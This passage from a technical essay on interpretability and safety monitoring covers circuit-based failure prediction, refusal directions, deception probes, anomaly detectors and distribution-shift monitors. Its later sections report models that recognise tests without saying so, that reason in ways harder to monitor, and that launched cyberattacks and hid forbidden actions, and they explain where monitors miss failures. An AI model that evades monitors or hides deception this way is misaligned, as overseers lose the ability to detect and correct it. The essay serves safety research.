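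A simpler explanation also fits. A network could answer "true" only when the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule is always right on familiar sequences, where equal counts guarantee that the first bracket is an opening one. On the new sequences the counts are always equal, so the first bracket alone decides the answer. The rule doesn't require any circuit to be suppressed on one kind of input and released on another.

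Under either explanation, the part of the network that responds to the first bracket behaves much like a dormant component. Ordinary training produced this part 18 times, without an attacker.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues found features that predict a model's rule while working against that rule. These findings are compatible because the two groups predict different things. Huang and colleagues rank a single model's answers, while Li and colleagues compare separately trained models.

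A sign-matching head can be good evidence that training has led a network towards the nesting rule, even if the head itself interferes with the rule. Similarly, painkiller sales are good evidence that a town has many fevers, although painkillers reduce fever. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the rule. A single model uses the same weights for every answer, so the useful question when judging its answers is whether the usual mechanism produced a particular one. A causal variable is a sensible place to look for evidence of that.

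Signs of this kind can fail when the process that produces them changes, and the attention heads were less predictive for networks trained with unfamiliar settings. Causal variables have a different weakness, because the evidence that they are causal comes from familiar inputs. Li and colleagues' ablations show how much a component's role can change on unfamiliar inputs, but the team altered whole attention patterns in tiny networks and did not test variables like those Huang and colleagues studied.

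Applying Li and colleagues' approach to a large language model would be difficult. They could check their predictions because they had hundreds of networks and knew both candidate rules in advance. A company with one new model has no comparable set of networks, and usually no list of the rules the model might have learned.

### Failures predicted from a circuit

Researchers can also use a circuit to work out an input that should make the model fail, and then try it. Wang and colleagues did this by repeating both names in the indirect object task.

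OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found two such failures in a model built to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. One task was to close a list with "]" if it was flat or "]]" if it was nested. In the circuit they found, one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

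An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the second head's cutoff is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.10, and a nested list with two gives 0.20, so the model closes both correctly. The circuit then suggests two ways to make it fail:

- Put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the flat list. The average rises towards that of a nested list, so the model should wrongly answer "]]".
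- Make the nested list longer. With two opening brackets among 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, so the model should wrongly answer "]".

Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model made both mistakes. The full model, before they removed anything outside the circuit, also made the second mistake, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore use a similar average, although the shared mistake doesn't prove it. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so this method cannot simply replace ordinary training.

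The second example comes from a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model counts the characters in the current line and compares the count with the width of earlier lines. To do this, certain attention heads attend from one line break to the previous one.

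Gurnee and colleagues then examined those heads in a wider range of text. In records of code changes, the heads sometimes attended to the symbol "@@", which can mark a place to restart the count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into an ordinary passage without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well as the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a new line where one was due. They compare the effect to a visual illusion in which surrounding marks make a line look longer or shorter.

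They also inserted 180 different pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the model's top prediction. A few pairs, mostly ones used in code, badly disrupted that prediction, and these also tended to draw the heads' attention. This makes it less likely that any odd insertion would have had the same effect.

The researchers could not have guessed from the original passages alone that "@@" would disrupt the heads. They first had to look at how the same heads behaved in other text. A circuit can guide a search for failures, but finding one this way doesn't establish how many others remain.

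### Ranking errors with a smaller circuit

If the circuit closely follows the model, it should have trouble with the same inputs. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tests this with circuits made small by further training. The method repeatedly removes the least important edges and trains a small set of added weights so the remaining circuit still reproduces the original model's output. It keeps each cut only if task accuracy and performance on other text stay within set limits.

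Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits were smaller than those from the best ordinary search in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Some were small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of their edges. However, these circuits are parts of the retrained model, so their relation to the original model has to be checked separately. They chose the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test prompts.

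Senthil Kumar then used the circuit's margin in favour of the right answer to predict which inputs the original model would get wrong. In the 11 cases with enough errors and a suitable measure, the condensed circuits had a median AUC-ROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for ordinary circuits with the same number of edges. The condensed circuit did better in 10 of the 11 cases.

Ordinary circuits at their full size did even better, with a median of 0.981, but in four cases the circuit contained every edge in the model. Such a circuit must score 1, because the model's own lead defines what counts as an error. Without those four cases, the medians are 0.931 for the full-size ordinary circuits and 0.829 for the condensed ones.

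The results are evidence that a small circuit can track how the original model's behaviour varies from prompt to prompt, which an average faithfulness score can hide. They don't extend to new environments, because the test prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts. The ranking also can't be used as it stands to warn of failures, because calculating the right answer's lead requires knowing the right answer.

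### Why a high AUC-ROC is not a safety bound

AUC-ROC measures how well a score ranks failures against successes. It doesn't depend on how common failures are, so a model that fails once in a hundred inputs and one that fails once in a million can have the same AUC-ROC.

Suppose a model fails on 100 of every million inputs, and engineers have a risk score with an AUC-ROC of 0.99. This is higher than every value but one in the table of Huang and colleagues' results. The engineers plan to block the riskiest inputs. Two very different scores could have this same AUC-ROC:

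| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| How it ranks the 100 failures | 99 above every success, 1 below every success | All above 99% of successes and below the other 1% |
| Inputs blocked to stop 99 failures | 99 | About 10,100 |
| Inputs blocked to stop all 100 | 1,000,000 | About 10,100 |

With score A, the engineers can stop most failures without blocking anything harmless, but the last failure gets a safer score than every success, so they would have to block every input to stop it. With score B, they can stop every failure, but about 99% of the inputs they block are harmless.

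Huang and colleagues used a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the second problem easy to miss. With 100 failures and 100 successes, score B's cutoff would block only about one success. A balanced set is reasonable for comparing rankings, but it doesn't show how often an alarm would be false in use.

A classifier with a respectable AUC-ROC can also miss most failures. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a classifier that reads a language model's early activations and predicts whether the model will fail to recover the right answer from a corrupted prompt. Its average AUC-ROC ranged from 0.749 to 0.797 across five models, but flagging the 10% of inputs it rated riskiest caught only 16.4% to 33.4% of the failures. Some of these misses may be unavoidable, because if 40% of inputs fail, flagging 10% can catch at most a quarter of the failures. The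 paper recommends using the classifier to decide which inputs deserve extra attention, where some misses are tolerable.

Better predictors would reduce the number of misses. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) presents one called Gnosis, which uses a model's internal activity throughout its answer and also works on larger versions of the model without retraining. But even a better predictor only ranks inputs by how likely the model is to fail on them, and the quality of that ranking can be hard to measure when failures are rare. Senthil Kumar could not score the indirect object task because the models made errors on at most 2% of the prompts.

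Engineers can get a bound by fixing a cutoff in advance and testing the model and the filter together. If they draw three million inputs at random from P and no failure gets past the filter, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate of undetected failures on P is at most one in a million. If the model fails on 100 inputs per million, the sample would contain about 300 failures, and the filter would have to catch all of them. The engineers would also need a way to recognise any failure the filter missed.

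Extending this limit to Q requires the same assumptions as extending the result of any other test on P, whether or not the engineers used a circuit to build the filter.

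## Safety-relevant findings and monitors in use

Refusing dangerous requests, recognising harmful intent and deceiving people matter far more for safety than choosing a name or closing a bracket. Findings about how models carry out these safety-relevant behaviours may also fail to carry over to new inputs. One response is to use the findings to monitor a model while it runs and intervene when its internal activity is unusual.

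### Refusal and harmful intent

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) describes a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that chat models stop refusing when researchers suppress a single direction in the models' activations, meaning one weighted combination of them. The direction matters on the prompts they tested, but other refusals may not depend on it. Joshi and colleagues note that a concept can take up several dimensions. In that case, researchers who use different datasets may find different directions, each capturing only part of the concept.

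For example, a model's signal for harmful intent might have one part that responds to openly harmful requests and another that responds to disguised ones. Researchers who tested only openly harmful requests would find the first part but could miss the second. A monitor that reads only the first part would miss disguised requests, even when the second part responds to them.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary experiments on how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds answers. The researchers wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about as good as guessing. They found that features for detecting harm interact with a refusal feature to draw attention away from the right option. Steering against the refusal feature raised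 accuracy to 93%.

This is good causal evidence about these 129 questions. But the mechanism reduces attention to an option already in the prompt. An ordinary request doesn't list the answer, so the model would have to withhold it in some other way, which the same feature may or may not control.

### Protecting the weights behind refusal

If researchers can find the weights that refusal depends on, developers might freeze them before training the model further. This may not preserve refusal, as a small example shows. Suppose a model refuses when w × h is greater than 1, where w is a weight equal to 2 and h is a harm signal from earlier layers. A dangerous request gives h = 0.8, so w × h is 1.6 and the model refuses.

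Developers freeze w and train the model on an unrelated task. The training changes the earlier layers, so the same request now gives h = 0.4. The score falls to 0.8 and the model complies, even though w has not changed.

To guarantee the refusal, developers would have to limit how far training can move h and show that training can't create a new route that overrides the refusal. In this example, the model still refuses as long as h falls by less than 0.3. Both requirements concern weights outside the protected set, and a limit for one request doesn't cover others.

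### Probes for harm and deception

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something from a model's activations. Some researchers build probes on sparse autoencoder features, hoping that interpretable features will be more reliable on new data. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which such probes failed under distribution shift. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave that research a lower priority, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

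Joshi and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data rather than to the autoencoders. They argue that the data were consistent with several representations, only some of which would have generalized. For instance, if harmful requests in the training data are always longer than harmless ones, a feature for length separates the two as well as a feature for harm does. A probe that uses length will then fail on short harmful requests.

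Deception is harder to study because researchers need examples where they know the model is deceiving someone. The easiest examples to collect are ones where they told the model to lie. A probe trained on these might learn to detect the instruction, and would then miss a model that deceives people without being told to. Munigety mentions earlier work that found features which activate on concepts related to deception, but such a feature might also activate when a model reads a story about a liar.

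### A feature that still detects but has less effect

Munigety's own experiments distinguish between using a feature to detect something and using it to control that thing. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small's activations at the last word of each of 2,000 prompts from the indirect object task. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the repeated name.

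Munigety then tested the ten most selective features by using them as monitors and by ablating them. One set of new prompts used different places and objects, and another changed the sentence structure, as in "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a book to".

| | Original prompts | New places and objects | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC as a monitor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
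| False alarms at a fixed threshold | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Model's average logit difference | 3.73 | 3.47 | 3.22 |
| Average drop when one feature is ablated | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

With the new sentence structure, the features were nearly as active as before and still detected their names perfectly, but ablating them had less than half the effect. The main name mover head kept almost all of its effect, so the circuit carried over better than the features did. The model also has other ways to reach the answer, since it still answered 98% of the original prompts correctly with 15 features ablated at once.

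The size of the decline is uncertain because, in a separate test on the original kind of prompt, ablating the same ten features lowered the logit difference by about 0.65 on average rather than 0.89. The feature for "Sid" had an effect of 0.85 in one test and 0.34 in the other. Measured from 0.65, the average effect fell by about a third.

The perfect AUC-ROC also came from an easy test. Munigety compared prompts in which a name was the right answer with prompts that didn't contain the name at all, so a simple text search for the name would have scored 1.00 too. A harder test would have used prompts that contain the name in the other role.

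False alarms rose from 1% to 4% even though the AUC-ROC stayed at 1.00. This can happen because engineers choose the threshold in advance, and activity that was safely below it on the original prompts can rise above it on new ones. On a million harmless prompts, false alarms would increase from 10,000 to 40,000.

For each of eight names missing from the training prompts, the most active feature was one of three outside the original ten. One of these three responded to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. A monitor built only from the original ten would have missed all three.

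Munigety estimates that such a monitor could cut the cost of mistakes by 99.1% in an imagined customer-service system. Without a monitor, 2% of drafts address the wrong person, and each mistake that reaches a customer costs $50, so mistakes cost $1,000 per 1,000 drafts. The saving depends on the monitor catching 99% of mistakes. If it caught only half of them in a new environment, mistakes would still cost $500 per 1,000 drafts, plus the cost of reviewing false alarms.

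### A guarantee that depends on a run-time check

Monitors could provide a more limited guarantee, which applies only while a run-time check finds that the model is using the known mechanism. If the check passes, the system uses the model's output. Otherwise it flags the input and uses a fallback, such as refusing, asking a person or running a simpler program.

Every input is either flagged or unflagged, so

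failure rate on Q = Q(unflagged and the model fails) + Q(flagged and the fallback fails).

If engineers can show that the first term is at most *a* and the second at most *b*, the system fails on at most a fraction *a* + *b* of the inputs from Q. The check doesn't supply a value for *a*, so engineers still have to show that the model rarely fails when the check passes.

In the silent-neuron network, this can be proved from the weights. Suppose the system flags any input that makes the neuron's output greater than 0 and refuses to answer it. Every unflagged input is then at most 1, and the model's output equals its input there, so the output can't exceed the limit of 4. The first term is therefore zero for any Q, even one consisting mostly of inputs outside the support of P. If refusing never counts as a failure, the second term is zero too.

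If Q is uniform on [0, 1.25], the system refuses 20% of inputs unnecessarily, because the model would have been safe on all of them. Engineers can use the weights again to choose a better threshold. The model's output stays below 4 as long as the neuron's output is no more than 0.27, so the system can accept every input up to 1.27.

Nobody can do this calculation yet for refusal or deception in a large language model, so engineers must estimate the first term from tests. Senthil Kumar's condensed circuits show how well a check might work on familiar inputs. When Senthil Kumar kept only the 70% of inputs on which the circuit was most confident, the accuracy of the answers rose from 78.1% to 91.1%. With an ordinary circuit of the same size, it rose to 84.4%.

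The model fails on 21.9% of all inputs. The check catches about 72% of these failures, but the model would have got roughly half of the flagged inputs right. Of the unflagged inputs, 8.9% are failures, so even a fallback that handled every flagged input correctly would leave an overall failure rate of 6.2%. All of these figures could change in a new environment.

Once a system is running, the second term is easier to measure than the first because operators know which inputs were flagged and can review how the fallback handled them. To look for unflagged failures, operators can audit a random sample of unflagged outputs. If 3,000 audits find no failure, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of unflagged outputs in that period were failures. This bound holds only if the auditors can recognise a failure, which is difficult if the model is good at deceiving them.

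The failure rate among unflagged inputs can be much higher than the first term. Suppose unflagged failures make up 0.1% of all inputs, but a new environment is so unfamiliar that the check flags 90% of inputs. Then 1% of unflagged outputs are failures. People who trust an output because it passed the check need to know the failure rate among unflagged inputs.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection is one way to build the check. Researchers record how a model works internally on trusted inputs, and the monitor flags a new input if the model seems to reach its answer in a different way. A simple example is Christiano and colleagues' defence for decision trees, which rejects inputs that pass through an unusually long series of questions. Counterfactual simulation could serve a similar purpose by testing whether the usual causal variable produced an answer.

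A model may use different components for a harmless question in an unfamiliar format, so an unusual mechanism doesn't always mean a failure. A familiar mechanism can also give a wrong answer when the rule changes, as with the shop that counts the end points of a price range. An attacker may be able to hide a backdoor that no efficient check can detect.

Long outputs make false alarms more common. Suppose a monitor checks every token of a 1,000-token answer and wrongly flags one token in a thousand on average. If these errors were independent, it would flag about 63% of harmless answers. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 tokens. Raising the threshold achieves this, but the monitor then misses more real anomalies.

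### Watching for shifts in circuits

Engineers can also monitor a stream of inputs instead of judging each one. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, do this for vision transformers, which process images, using two circuit-based measures that don't require labels for the new images. Before deployment, engineers can use Dependency Depth Bias to compare several models and help them choose one for the new data. After deployment, they can use the Circuit Shift Score to predict how well the model performs as its inputs change.

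Peng and colleagues report that, on average, the first of these measures correlated with performance 13.4% better than existing measures did, and the second 34.1% better. A 34.1% gain would raise a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.67 if it is relative, or to about 0.84 if it is in percentage points. Either gain would make the score more useful as a warning, but would not limit how often the model fails.

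A changed circuit doesn't always hurt performance, which is one reason Banerjee and colleagues also compare the circuits for different classes. If the circuits for dogs and guitars both change but stay distinct, the model may still tell the two apart, in which case an alarm based on change alone would be false.

A score for a whole stream of inputs can also miss rare failures. If one image in 100,000 contains a trigger, the average circuit barely changes. This kind of monitoring is better at detecting a gradual change, such as a hospital replacing its scanners, than a single malicious input.

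### Monitors with proofs but no circuits

Some monitors come with mathematical guarantees and ignore circuits altogether. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose one called D3M, which works as follows:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer represents many plausible versions of the final step instead of one.
2. Draw a batch of source inputs and sample predictions from these versions. Record the largest share of the batch on which any sampled set of predictions disagrees with the main model.
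3. Repeat this for many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
4. In deployment, calculate the same figure for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95% of the normal values.

D3M is based on the idea that models fitted to the source data should agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. If nothing has changed, each check has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so daily checks would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, under certain assumptions about how the inputs and the correct answers change. They tested it on data that included medical images from different hospitals and patient records used to predict death within 14 days.

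Some assumption about the correct answers is unavoidable. Suppose a hospital keeps seeing the same kinds of patient, but a new treatment saves many who would previously have died. The model's inputs look the same as before, so nobody can tell from them that its predictions are now wrong. Monitoring the model's circuits doesn't help, because identical inputs produce identical activations.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a few true labels to avoid assumptions about the shift. Another model predicts the labels of many inputs, and the method then uses the true labels to correct the result. The paper notes that methods without labels rely on hard-to-validate assumptions about the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

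For example, suppose the guessed labels for 10,000 inputs give an error rate of 4%. On 200 inputs with true labels, the guesses give 5% but the real rate is 7%. The guessed rate is 2 percentage points too low there, so the corrected estimate is 6%. This estimate is right on average even if the guesses are poor, but poor guesses make it less precise.

The monitor raises an alarm when, with high confidence, the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that it ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs and however the inputs change. The labelled inputs must be random draws from the current environment.

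This theorem limits false alarms but not missed failures, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is safe. Averaging over time can also hide a sudden problem. Suppose the original error rate is 1% and the tolerance is 1 percentage point. After 99 days at 1% and one day at 50%, the average is 1.49%, which is within the tolerance.

The inequality behind the method works in both directions, so engineers could also use it to calculate an upper limit on the average error rate so far. This would give a safety bound for the observed period without requiring any knowledge of the model's internals. The bound would not cover future inputs, because the method does not assume that they will resemble past ones.

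| Monitor | What it uses from the new environment | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Shift Score | Unlabelled images and the model's circuits | Measured correlation with performance |
| D3M | Unlabelled inputs | Proofs that depend on how inputs and answers change |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | Unlabelled inputs and a few true labels | A proved limit on false alarms under any shift |

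### How laboratories use these tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that reading what models write may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

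The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cases where models launched cyberattacks on real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Each investigation concerns one known event, so its findings are useful even if they don't carry over to new inputs.

Anthropic runs monitors in production that read a model's internal activity, and tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis for these monitors. Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

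Natural language autoencoders are one such tool. Munigety describes a pair of language models in which one writes a description of an activation and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model recognised it was being tested without saying so. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in use, so a bound based on tests may not hold there.

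The descriptions also include false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training doesn't make these less common. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general topic rather than specific details, or when they recur at neighbouring words. The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, so the descriptions could leave out a sign of deception.

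An imperfect monitor can still help as a second layer. Suppose monitoring a model's written output misses 10% of failures and monitoring its activations misses 20%. If the misses are independent, only 2% of failures get past both monitors. But if the activation monitor misses every failure that the output monitor misses, 10% still get past both. Without evidence about how the misses overlap, engineers can only rely on the combined miss rate being at most 10%, and even this assumes that both monitors' rates hold in the new environment.

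### Pragmatic interpretability and the causal-inference reply

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and judges progress by experiments. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the team uses proxy tasks, which stand in for important safety problems but can be tested on today's models.

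An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and have features that look meaningful, yet be of little help in detecting harmful requests. Testing on a proxy task reveals this quickly. It also lets researchers compare a complicated method with a simple one, and choose the simple one if it works as well.

Joshi and colleagues reply that a method can succeed on a proxy task for reasons that don't apply to the real problem. Their examples are probes that failed under distribution shift.

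The disagreement is partly about how much evidence is needed for a given purpose. Suppose one probe detects harmful intent and another detects formal wording, and both score perfectly on a proxy task in which the harmful requests are the formal ones. A pragmatic researcher could add informal harmful requests, and the second probe would fail on them. Varied proxy tasks can therefore rule out many wrong explanations without any theory of identifiability. But each new task rules out only the explanations that fail on it, and researchers have to think of the right task first.

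Researchers can use identifiability theorems to work out in advance what variety their data need. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this help also depends on the theorems' assumptions, and that whether those assumptions hold once a model is deployed is a practical question. They regard guarantees about individual cases as exceptionally difficult to obtain.
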